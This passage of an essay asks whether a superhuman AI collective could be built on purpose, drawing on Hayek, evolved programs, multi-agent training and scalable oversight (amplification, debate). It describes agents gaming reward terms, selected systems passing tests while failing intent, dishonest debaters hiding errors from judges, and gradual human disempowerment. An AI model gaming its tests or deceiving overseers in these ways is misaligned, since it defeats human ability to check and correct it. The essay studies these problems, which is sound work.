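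Dyson takes this idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who held that the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself. For the roads, this means no shorter calculation would tell you exactly where every car will be at five o'clock, so you would have to let the cars drive and see. People deliberately built the first digital computers in the 1940s, but in *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson says he thinks people are now building large systems of a different kind, in which the computing lies in the connections and not in the code, and that "nobody's organizing it".

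But a company did organise the traffic map. It wrote the software and decided which data to collect and which routes to suggest. It could reroute thousands of cars by hiding the shortcuts past schools, even though it couldn't predict which driver would end up on which street. An incomplete model can still be useful, as when traffic engineers estimate how long a queue will get without following each car in it. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than that the system has no maker, and Dyson himself goes on to say that people can build a thing without understanding it.

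### Results that nobody intends

Some recent writers on AI risk accept that a powerful collective could form without a designer and worry about whom it would serve. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have looked after people partly because they depended on them. A government funded by taxes on wages has to keep workers reasonably healthy and content, and an army of conscripts may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems do the work and the fighting, that dependence ends. People might keep their votes and their right to complain, but would have less influence through either.

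In this scenario, humans lose influence without any AI seizing power. Each firm automates because its competitors do, and each government allows it because it wants growth. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that depend less on human workers and customers have more reason to lobby for laws that suit machines. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible, which would be an existential catastrophe.

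The argument requires AI that is cheaper than people at most of what institutions need, but not superintelligence. It also requires that people fail to act together while they still can, which is the easiest part to doubt. Governments have banned profitable things before, such as leaded petrol, but they took decades to do it, and AI, unlike lead, could argue against a ban. The argument is also more about intention than ability, since somebody deliberately chooses each step towards the outcome but nobody chooses the outcome itself.

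*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, concerns a faster version of the same problem. In the "patchwork" described earlier, general ability would come from the agents hiring each other. A developer's tests might find every agent harmless and incapable of much outside its speciality, but they would not show what the network can do or when it had gained general ability. No single developer would have decided to give it that ability.

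Tomašev and colleagues propose to keep the agents in "sandbox" economies, which are markets with either no connection to the outside world or a guarded one. Every agent would have a reputation to lose and a fixed identity tied to a legally responsible owner. Agents that harm others would pay for the damage, much as a polluter pays a pollution tax. The market would keep records for auditors, and trading would halt automatically if activity suddenly got out of control.

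Nobody has tried these proposals on a market of very capable agents. They also depend on keeping agents from trading elsewhere, which gets harder as the outside market becomes more profitable. But they rest on the idea that people can shape a collective nobody designed by choosing the rules its members must follow. If so, a company that wanted a patchwork could instead use the rules to encourage one, by opening a well-run market, admitting the right specialists and waiting for the patchwork to form.

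### Companies, auctions and linked groups

People have been making collectives on purpose for centuries. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a charter to trade with the East Indies. The charter created the East India Company, with a governor, a committee and a monopoly. Its founders wanted pepper, and nobody in 1600 designed it to rule an empire, but by 1803 it ruled large parts of India and had an army of about 200,000 men.

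The East India Company did things that no merchant could have done alone, but it wasn't a superintelligence. A letter from London took around half a year to reach Calcutta, and in 1772, a few years after taking over the revenues of Bengal, the company had to ask the British government for a loan. A system that met Genewein and colleagues' threshold would presumably have foreseen that need. Chartered companies show that people can found a collective that is more capable than any of its members, but they are much weaker evidence that people can found one that is more capable than everybody.

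Auctions come closer to Hayek's subject because they collect scattered knowledge through prices, and somebody has to write their rules. In 2016 and 2017 the United States government used one to move part of the radio spectrum from television to mobile networks. Stations named their price for giving up their frequencies, and telephone companies bid for the space. The bidders paid nearly 20 billion dollars. Before accepting a lower price from any station, software had to check that the stations staying on air could still fit into the remaining channels without interference, which is very hard to work out for thousands of stations. The economists and computer scientists who designed the auction couldn't have said beforehand which stations would sell or for how much, which is why an auction was needed.

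*Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994), by the economist John McMillan, describes an earlier sale in New Zealand in which the winner paid only the second-highest bid and there was no minimum price. One firm that had offered 100,000 New Zealand dollars paid six dollars. Later designers learned from such cases and wrote better rules within a few years. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such orders can only arise without design, although an auction performs only one narrow task.

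Louis Rosenberg has tried to build a more general collective out of people. He runs Unanimous AI, which sells the technology he tests, so he has a commercial interest in the results. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024), Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues gave groups of about 35 people a standard intelligence test of visual puzzles. A group that size is usually too large for a productive conversation, so the software divided it into small subgroups that discussed each puzzle by text. An AI agent in each subgroup passed the subgroup's main points to another, so arguments could spread through the whole group without anyone reading everything.

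People who took the test alone got 45.6% of the answers right on average, while the linked groups got 80.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues put the groups in the 97th percentile, equivalent to a gain of 28 IQ points. They suggest that larger groups could lead to collective superintelligence.

That suggestion goes far beyond the data. About one person in 33 scores at or above the 97th percentile alone, so a group of 35 typical test-takers would contain roughly one such person. The groups may have done no better than their best member, whereas the inequality quoted earlier from *Superminds Test* requires a group to beat its best member. Finding out who is right and persuading 34 others is still an achievement, and many committees fail to do it. But intelligence-test puzzles, unlike the problem of planning a power network, have short answers that people can recognise as correct once somebody explains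 them.

None of these collectives is superintelligent, so they can't refute the view that a superintelligent one would have to arise by itself. But they are counterexamples to the general argument for that view, which was that no one can deliberately make an order that uses more knowledge than its maker has.

### From "cannot be created" to "cannot be specified"

Hayek never held that general reason in its strong form. In *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), he pointed out that a chemist cannot make a crystal by placing its molecules one at a time, but can create the conditions in which a crystal forms. The chemist cannot control where a particular molecule goes or exactly how large each crystal becomes. Hayek thought that societies can similarly use forces people understand to produce orders far more complex than any they could assemble piece by piece, but that they control only the general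 character of the result.

In a society the conditions are largely rules, and people can deliberately change some of them, especially laws. Hayek later thought it at least conceivable that an order could be spontaneous even if someone had written all its rules on purpose, because its details would still depend on circumstances that whoever wrote them didn't know. The American spectrum auction fits this description well.

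The lawyer Timothy Sandefur, writing in Cato Unbound (2009), went further and doubted that anyone can separate constructed orders from spontaneous ones. A group of men constructed the Constitution of the United States, but it also looks like the product of a spontaneous order when viewed as part of the history of English and American common law. Every designer borrows from the past, and people construct the rules that compete within a spontaneous order. If Sandefur is right, whether a collective arose or was designed depends partly on how much of its history one considers.

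The view therefore holds only as a claim about what a designer can specify. The grid operator can choose which agents to admit, what each may change and how to reward them, but it cannot write out the plan they will produce. Choosing those rules in order to get a superhuman planner is deliberate creation in the weak sense, like growing a crystal.

Hayek argued that commands to individual members of a spontaneous order can't improve it, since only the members know the circumstances they are responding to. An engineer who forbids one agent to open a switch may not know that thirty other agents have made plans that depend on it. Hayek's claim is too strong as a universal rule, because if opening the switch would cut power to a hospital, forbidding it is worth the disruption. But his argument does mean that the operator can't easily fix the plan one piece at a time, and may have to change the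 rules and let the agents start again.

In Hayek's crystal example, people can use the forces that produce an order *if they understand those forces*. Chemists know what makes salt crystallise, and auction designers have both a theory of bidding and expensive past mistakes to learn from. Nobody has a comparable theory of which rules would turn a thousand ordinary agents into a superintelligent planner, and Hayek warned that an order produced by common rules may not be beneficial. An operator without such a theory could still try many sets of rules and keep whichever gave the fewest outages.

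## The view that people can build what they do not understand

An operator with a way to test sets of rules can try many of them and keep the best one without knowing why it works best. Some writers think that this is all deliberate creation requires. They conclude that people could build a superintelligent collective even though they may never understand it.

Dyson writes that "it is entirely possible to build something without understanding it," and he thinks people could build a working brain this way. He sees this as a loophole in what he calls the third law of artificial intelligence, which is that anything simple enough for people to understand is too simple to be intelligent. The law might reassure someone who assumes that nobody can build a superhuman machine before understanding intelligence, but the loophole undermines that assumption.

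Dyson asserts the law without arguing for it, and if a programmer counts as understanding the chess engine that beats her, the law looks doubtful. But the loophole doesn't depend on the law, since people could build things they don't understand even if intelligence turned out to be simple. Saba made a similar reply to Landgrebe and Smith, but he left open how a builder could aim for a particular ability.

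### Making without knowing how

Turing (1950) arrived at an answer while estimating how long it would take to program a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people could finish in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed programming a simple "child" machine and teaching it, then trying another to see whether it learned better or worse. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. It should be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a way to fix it.

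Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas the user in ordinary computing wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. But he expected the teacher to be able to predict the learning machine's behaviour to some extent.

Ashby argued that a machine can do more than its designer can, despite the obvious objection that it can select only what its designer made it select. In a 1952 paper on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, he replied that a machine that learns from experience gets part of its design from its surroundings. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he added a comparison with physical power. A stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the fuel, though a medieval engineer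 might have said that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. Choices can work the same way. A gardener who picks a sieve doesn't have to pick out each stone, because the sieve does it for him.

Ashby had built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and about 300,000 possible settings taken from a table of random numbers. Whenever the needles strayed from the centre, the machine switched settings until the needles stayed centred. Ashby chose that condition without having worked out which settings would meet it.

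The philosopher Daniel Dennett traces the idea back to Darwin. In 1868 a hostile critic summed up natural selection as the absurd claim that, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), Dennett accepts this summary but denies that the claim is absurd. He sees a parallel in Turing's discovery that a machine can calculate without knowing what arithmetic is. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he calls what both men found "competence without comprehension". The parallel is a little loose, because the programmer of Turing's calculating machine may understand what it does even though the machine does not. Darwin's case is the relevant one here, because the process that does the making understands nothing.

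### How much choosing a test can do

Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose he wants a plumber and knows only Brown and Green. When he decides on Green, he makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, because

$$\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$$

Both have selected the same plumber, but the secretary had many more numbers to reject.

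The grid operator can do the same with plans. If it generates a million of them, simulates each one and keeps the plan with the fewest outages, the selection amounts to $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits. The number is the same whether every engineer understands the winning plan or none does. It measures only how many alternatives the operator rejected, so picking a plan at random would also be a 20-bit selection. The operator's selection is useful only because it rejected plans for having more outages.

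Twenty bits is also little compared with the forty thousand needed to specify the agents' plan, which has forty thousand changes, if each is either made or not made. No operator could generate enough random plans for a good one to turn up by luck. Ashby knew this was the main objection to his method. He gave the example of a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Testing every combination would take $100^{1000}$ trials, which no computer could ever finish. But if each component can be tested independently, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one a second they take a little over a day.

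Most real problems are somewhere between these extremes. Changes to a power network affect each other, so the operator can't test each one separately, but a change in one valley may have little effect on another. Ashby claimed only that an enormous number of combinations doesn't prove the method hopeless, and he was right. But whether selection succeeds depends on the problem, particularly on whether a partly good solution scores better than a bad one.

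### Hillis's sorting programs

The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis used this kind of selection to evolve programs on the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 small processors that worked at the same time. *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves* (Hillis, 1996) explains the procedure using the example of alphabetizing words.

He first states the goal, which he can do without knowing how to reach it. The computer then generates perhaps a hundred million random sequences of instructions and runs them all. None of them can alphabetise, but one may happen to put two words in the right order. The computer scores each program by how close it came, keeps the best tenth and deletes the rest. It makes new programs by swapping pieces between pairs of survivors, much as sex mixes the genes of two parents, and adds some random changes. It then scores the new generation and repeats the cycle many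 thousands of times. Six rounds of keeping the best tenth are as selective as one round of keeping the best in a million, and each round after the first starts from programs already better than random ones.

Hillis says he ended up with a program that sorted perfectly and more efficiently than any he could have written by hand. When he read it, he was "unable to tell you how it works".

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reports a search for *sorting networks* that can be compared with the best human designs. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps such as "compare the third number with the seventh, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". For three numbers, it is enough to compare the first two, then the last two, then the first two again. This turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, and finally 1, 2, 3. Finding a short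 list for sixteen numbers is hard. The best human design needed 65 comparisons in 1962 and 63 in 1964. In 1969 one mathematician got it down to 62 and another, Green, to 60.

Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. The computer scored each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly, and only the better half could breed. The best network needed 65 comparisons, no better than the human design of 1962. Progress had stopped because the population had settled on a few decent networks that couldn't improve without first getting worse. Nearly every network also sorted most of the sample lists correctly, so their scores were almost the same.

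He then let the tests evolve too. Each test, called a "parasite", was a group of 10 to 20 lists to sort, and it scored a point for every list that the network it tested got wrong. Whenever one type of network became common, parasites that exploited its weaknesses spread. With parasites, the best network needed 61 comparisons, which beat every human design except Green's.

The method came within one comparison of the best human design, but it relied partly on human knowledge. Most of the short networks people had found began with the same 32 comparisons. Hillis supplied these, so evolution had to find only the last 29. He also knew from Green's design how short a good network could be.

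Hillis could also be sure that the result worked, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list. With sixteen places, there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, such lists, and a computer can try them all. Nobody had to understand the network to know that it would never fail, but few other useful things can be tested this thoroughly.

Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, is more cautious than Dyson about how little a builder needs to know. He says that connecting a lot of artificial neurons and hoping for thought is not a practical plan. He compares building an intelligence to simulating a fluid. Physicists can reproduce whirlpools and even turbulence with simple particles that bounce around a grid like billiard balls, without calculating how real molecules interact. This is a useful reply to Landgrebe and Smith, who use turbulence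 as an example of something nobody can model. But the physicists knew a lot about fluids, including which few properties their particles had to preserve. Hillis also admits that if his sorting programs hadn't worked, he would have had very little idea how to fix them.

### Why people say that modern AI is grown

The repeated adjustment by which developers train a neural network is called *gradient descent*. A network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training needs a measure of error $L$. For each parameter $w$, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply, and then moves $w$ a little in the direction that lowers it:

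$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{dL}{dw}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a model predicts the number of outages as $w$ times the length of a storm in hours, and $w$ starts at 1. A two-hour storm causes six outages, but the model predicts two. The squared error is 16 and its slope with respect to $w$ is −16, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the new value of $w$ is 2.6. The prediction rises to 5.2. Another step takes $w$ to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3, the value that fits the data.

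Engineers choose the form of a language model's network, the data and the measure of error, which is how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. They don't choose the value of any of its billions of parameters or know in advance what most of them will do. The computer uses the slope of the error to work out which way to move each parameter, so one example can teach the network much more than a pass or a fail. Turing had worried about the limit of teaching only by reward and punishment, noting that the pupil can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments.

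Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI, describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a companion page to their book, they argue that the field achieved its recent feats without much understanding of intelligence. They add that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

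Their claim about recent progress is the stronger of the two. Natural selection shows that intelligence can arise without a maker who understands it, but it had no goal and took billions of years, so it doesn't show that anyone can create intelligence on purpose. With gradient descent, developers deliberately created programs that could converse and write software, without being able to write down how such programs work. But calling these programs "grown" can make the process sound more passive than it is. A farmer who doesn't understand how a seed becomes wheat still has to know about soil, and developers know a great deal about which networks and data train well.

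### Training a group to divide its work

So far selection has produced single programs. To build a collective, it also has to produce an organisation, including rules for who works on what and who shares information with whom. Developers usually write these rules by hand, but in 2026 several groups trained them.

The best-known example is Agent Swarm, part of the Kimi K2.5 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a main agent that decides how to split a complex task into smaller ones and creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time. According to Kimi's announcement, the system can use up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 calls to tools such as web search, with no roles or workflow set in advance.

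Moonshot trained the main agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes whatever it did in the better attempts more likely. The sub-agents stayed fixed. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, explains that the reward had three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{result}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finished}}$$

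The first part rewards a good final result, the second rewards running sub-agents in parallel, and the third rewards finishing sub-tasks. Without the second part, a main agent tends to do all the work itself and never finds out whether delegating would help. But an agent could earn the second and third rewards by creating many pointless sub-agents with easy jobs. Moonshot therefore reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result was rewarded.

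According to Kimi, the swarm finishes tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the model card for *Kimi K2.5* lists scores of 78.4% for the swarm and 60.6% for one agent. But one agent with better management of its limited memory scored 74.9%, so the swarm may account for only the last 3.5 points. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%. A later version, K2.6, can use 300 sub-agents. Zhang warns that all these figures for the size of the swarms come from the company and that nobody has independently reproduced the training.

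In *SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, several models directed swarms. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but this saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with slightly fewer. Keeping many agents busy is easier than finding them work worth doing in parallel. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that sub-agents slightly improved the final score on programming tasks, at several times the cost. On three hard tasks with up to 20 hours of agent time, the groups eventually overtook single agents at equal cost, except where their code broke.

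Researchers can also train a team that has no main agent. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model, with no leader, roles or speaking order. Each agent could send messages to the others and read theirs at any time. In one task, each agent received a secret number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in order. The prompt explained the task and gave an example of a message, but the agents had to learn when to send messages, when to read them and when they had enough information.

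Every member of a team received the same reward:

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \cdot \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right)$$

$S$ is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a token is a short piece of text. A team that succeeds using half its allowance gets 0.875, and a team that fails gets 0. Eight separate teams attempted each problem. Training then raised the probability of everything the better teams had written and lowered the probability of everything the worse teams had written, without anyone working out which messages had helped.

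After 200 rounds, the teams succeeded 93% of the time. Most had settled on a simple procedure in which each agent sent its number to everybody once, and hardly any agent checked its messages before sending. Teams trained to imitate successful attempts succeeded only 35% of the time.

In a second task, the agents searched a branching maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. To check whether talking helped, Jha and colleagues compared each team with an equal number of agents that had trained and searched separately. Teams of six beat six separate agents by about seven percentage points, because the members claimed different branches and reported dead ends. This is close to what the *Superminds Test* inequality requires.

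But the teams learned to search well only after the researchers had shown them examples, much as Hillis supplied his first 32 comparisons. Larger teams also had trouble collecting the secret numbers. If each number has a 95% chance of reaching an agent and being recorded correctly, an agent in a team of four collects the other three numbers 86% of the time, but an agent in a team of sixteen collects the other fifteen only 46% of the time. The trained teams still worked fairly well with eight agents but struggled with sixteen.

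These experiments show that selection can produce an organisation as well as a mind. They involve small models or modest gains, and none of the groups is anywhere near superintelligent. They are also poor examples of groups that humans cannot understand, since Jha and colleagues could read the messages and explain what their teams had learned. Much larger groups exist. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to the general argument, the method does not require people to be able to understand the result.

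### What passes the test and what people wanted

The main objection to this view is that selection produces whatever passes the test, which may not be what the builder wanted. Jha and colleagues saw this when they changed the secret-number task so that each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct. An agent that sends its number helps only its teammates, so more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending theirs, and many eventually sent nothing. Success fell to 13%. This small change in the reward was enough to train away the cooperation the researchers wanted. The same change did no harm in the maze, where a report from one agent could help another earn its own reward.

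Ashby's most ambitious example has the same problem. He imagined a machine that would search for a way to organise society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. A state that put its unemployed in labour camps and kept everyone else under curfew could meet all three conditions. Ashby would presumably have rejected such a state, but his machine would have stopped searching once it found one.

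A builder who notices such a failure can add a condition and start again. Hillis's parasites did some of this automatically by finding the lists that his networks got wrong. But parasites can find only the kinds of failure that the score counts. Pagie and Mitchell, who studied the kind of evolution Hillis used, also present evidence that solutions can succeed by exploiting the particular tests they face, and so become less general. Hillis could check for this with his 65,536 lists, but the grid operator has no complete list of storms, faults and heatwaves, let alone of the things people would mind a planner doing.

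The operator can't try thousands of plans on the real network either, so it would have to choose among them in a simulation. Ashby recommended this, and pointed out that astronomers had found Neptune in a few months by calculation when a search with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. But a plan can score well because of a mistake in the simulation. So part of Landgrebe and Smith's demand for a model still applies. The operator needs a good model of the network and the people who use it, though not of the planner's reasoning.

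An operator can therefore use selection to create an ability on purpose, but may still end up with a planner that moves outages to villages whose meters don't report them.

### Whether trusting a program is like trusting a pilot

Hillis argued that people who might be frightened to fly in an aeroplane controlled by an evolved program that nobody understands already fly with human pilots. A pilot's brain came from a very similar process, and nobody can explain how it works either. He had much less confidence in the aeroplane itself, which many clever engineers had designed very precisely. He recalled a flight on which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky read out a card from the seat pocket about the hundreds of thousands of tiny parts working together to keep them safe, and asked whether that made Hillis feel confident.

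Hillis is right that people don't need to understand a mind to trust it. Airline passengers trust pilots on the basis of licences, flying hours and accident records, which are better grounds than faith. Dyson, by contrast, says our relationship with true AI will always be a matter of faith and not proof.

These grounds work partly because pilots are people. An examiner tests a pilot in a few dozen situations and assumes that the rest of her mind is normal. The pilot doesn't want to die, she knows without being told that the passengers would rather land late than crash, and if she does something odd, the co-pilot can ask her why. The examiner doesn't know these things about an evolved program. Hillis says his programs' lives depended on sorting well, but that made them good at sorting and didn't select for anything else. People also know from long experience how pilots fail, for example through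 tiredness or drink, and can set rules about both.

Pilots also make mostly separate mistakes. If one misreads an instrument, the pilots of other aeroplanes probably won't misread theirs at the same time. But a thousand agents copied from one model may all misjudge the same rare fault at once.

Hillis also gives too little credit to aeroplane engineering. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators can often trace the cause to a particular part, and the manufacturer can change that part in every other aeroplane of the same type. They can do this because engineers know what each part is for, which Hillis did not know about his sorting programs. The grid operator could test a failed planner again or train a new one, but without knowing what its parts are for, the operator might not know whether it had removed the fault or only stopped it from showing up in the tests.

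## The view that it can be built from steps people can check

If the operator knew what each part of the planner's reasoning was for, it could look for the fault instead of guessing. Some researchers think builders can keep that knowledge, even when the whole collective is too big for anyone to understand, by building it from steps that are each small enough for one person to understand. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on will ultimately be based on something a human fully understood.

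The operator's engineers could already follow most of the agents' messages one at a time. But they had no reason to think that sound steps would add up to a sound plan, and they had no way to find an unsound step.

### A million steps of ten minutes

Suppose the operator asks an engineer whether to adopt the plan, gives her ten minutes, and lets her put ten smaller questions to assistants. She might ask whether the hospitals keep their supply and what the new lines will cost to maintain. Each assistant also has ten minutes and ten assistants. This goes on for six levels, until the questions are as small as whether one transformer can carry a certain load. The number of steps is

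$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \cdots + 10^6 = 1{,}111{,}111$$

At ten minutes each, the steps take about 185,000 hours, or 93 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. Nobody could read them all, but any engineer could read any one step, because another engineer wrote it in ten minutes.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano studied an idealised version of this tree, which he called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if she had such a machine too, so the tree goes on forever. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano calls it the best precisely specified model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment".

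With ten levels instead of six, a tree like this would contain more than 900,000 working years of thought. By comparison, the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence would put in a few hundred thousand working years. But a million people working ten minutes each may achieve much less than a smaller group working the same total hours.

### Teaching a model to stand in for the tree

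Nobody can hire a million engineers for one question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train an AI model to do the assistants' work, which they called *iterated amplification*. A person $H$ answers questions with the help of several copies of a model $X$, and the person and the copies together form a team called $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. The model then learns to imitate the team:

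$$X_{\text{new}} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_{\text{old}})$$

At first the model $X$ answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that are easy enough to do alone. The model learns to answer those. The person can then give it easy questions and combine its answers to solve slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. If all goes well, the model ends up answering roughly as an enormous team of copies of the person would. Nobody has to write down a test for a good answer, because the person sets the standard by how they split the questions and weigh the replies.

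Christiano and colleagues tried this on five puzzles. One was like being given a fixed shuffle of 64 cards and asked where a card would be after, say, 40 shuffles. This question can be split into two: where the card will be after 20 shuffles, and where a card starting from that place will be after 20 more. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on the right answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

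A short program played the person's part throughout. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the results therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting problems in the real world.

The method also discards the tree after training. The finished model answers the top question directly, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it may do so in a totally different way from the one the person taught it. People can't check the model's own steps, even if they could have checked the steps used to train it, so they are in the same position as with a model produced by selection. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the current model together inspect the model at intervals during training, which helps only if they can understand what they see.

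An operator who wants checkable steps could keep the tree. A thousand agents that each spent a minute per step would finish all 1,111,111 steps in under nineteen hours, if no agent had to wait for another.

### Whether understanding survives being cut up

In 2018, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's proposal on the grounds that understanding may be lost when work is divided into such small pieces. Someone who spends five years learning physics acquires concepts she didn't have at the start, and they let her see at a glance what would otherwise take pages. Helpers who forget everything after ten minutes can pass each other notes about those concepts, but none of them ever learns the concepts.

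Making the steps even smaller could avoid this problem. If each helper only follows a rule such as "if the note has a 1 on it, pass it to the left", the tree can carry out any computation, including one that amounts to a brilliant physicist. But then the result no longer depends on the helpers' good sense. They would follow the rules just as faithfully if the computation were producing a plan they'd hate, and they couldn't discover this by checking every step.

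Christiano answers that the tree only has to work better than a single copy, even if it isn't a good way to think. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, a new model can learn from the team, and copies of that model can form the next team. Human organisations also outperform individuals despite office politics, which the copies don't have.

That reply is fair about ability, but it assumes that each round of imitation loses less than the teamwork gained. If a team is 10% better than its members, and the model that copies it is 10% worse than the team, the model is slightly worse than the members. The reply is weaker about understanding, because the improvement comes from a model that no longer thinks in ten-minute steps.

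Ought, a nonprofit research lab, tested the idea with people. In one experiment, programmers worked on the same problem in ten-minute turns and could leave only code and notes for the next person. In another, people judged claims about film reviews one step of an argument at a time, without reading the whole review. These were small pilot studies, and neither showed that a team working this way could solve problems too hard for one able person.

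Anthropic has since reported a much larger case from mathematics. In August 2026 its model Claude wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. The work was a graph of 29,511 smaller theorems, whose proofs averaged about 440 lines. It took 11 days, with little human help. This is close to Christiano's tree, and here the pieces did combine into a complete proof. But mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the concepts that Yudkowsky worries about already existed.

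### Why reading a sample isn't enough

Suppose the tree says that the plan is safe, and one of its 1,111,111 steps contains an error that makes this false. An inspector who reads 1,000 steps at random will come across it with a probability of

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}111{,}111} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}111}$$

That is about once in 1,100 tries, and 1,000 steps already take a month of work. The inspector must read half the tree to have an even chance.

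Checking a sample of steps works much better if the conclusion can survive a few mistakes. If it would take 1,000 bad steps to make the plan unsafe, the same inspector would find at least one of them about 59% of the time. Sampling therefore suits a forecast of winter demand that averages thousands of households better than a claim that no switch in the network can ever close at the wrong moment, which a few mistakes could invalidate.

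### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a quicker way to find the bad step. Two AI models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. If one argues that the plan is safe and gives ten reasons, the other picks one to challenge as false. The first must then defend that reason with ten more, and the process repeats. After six choices, they reach a question the judge can settle in ten minutes. The judge reads seven steps in all, which takes a little over an hour, and the model that is right about the last step wins.

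On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes compares amplification and debate using the example of planning a trip. With amplification, you divide the job among copies of a model. In a debate, two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's choice.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can decide any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory. This holds even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. They also ran a small test in which the judge was a program that identified a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

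Debate has also worked with language. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about short stories they weren't allowed to read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The debaters knew more than the judges but weren't much cleverer, and the stories were short enough that a single sentence from the text could usually expose a lie.

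### Errors that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found ways to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used. One trick was to use vague words and later choose whatever meaning suited the debater. To counter it, they let opponents question a copy of the debater who hadn't seen where the argument went next. But they had no fix for what they called *obfuscated arguments*.

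Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that was published as a challenge to codebreakers. Everybody knows that it is a product of smaller primes, and nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number $X$ and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. It has no prime factor above $X$.
3. So it has no prime factors other than itself.

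One of the first two claims must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and if she could keep doing that as the ranges were split, she could factor the number. So she can only say that her opponent's argument has a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about hers. Whatever step the judge picks in either argument will almost certainly be correct.

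Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might see through this example, since the two arguments look so different. In their physics debates, however, they could no longer tell the honest argument from the dishonest one by appearance. The dishonest debater supports a false answer with a claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, until the argument is full of false claims that even the debater can't locate. Honest arguments were also long. Some had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument tree filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win.

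Researchers studying debate concluded that it may let people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, but only if those arguments are small compared with the computation used in training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's reasoning can be quite short while the same reasoning, broken into steps a human can judge, is too long for any AI to write out.

### Asking for odds instead of the error

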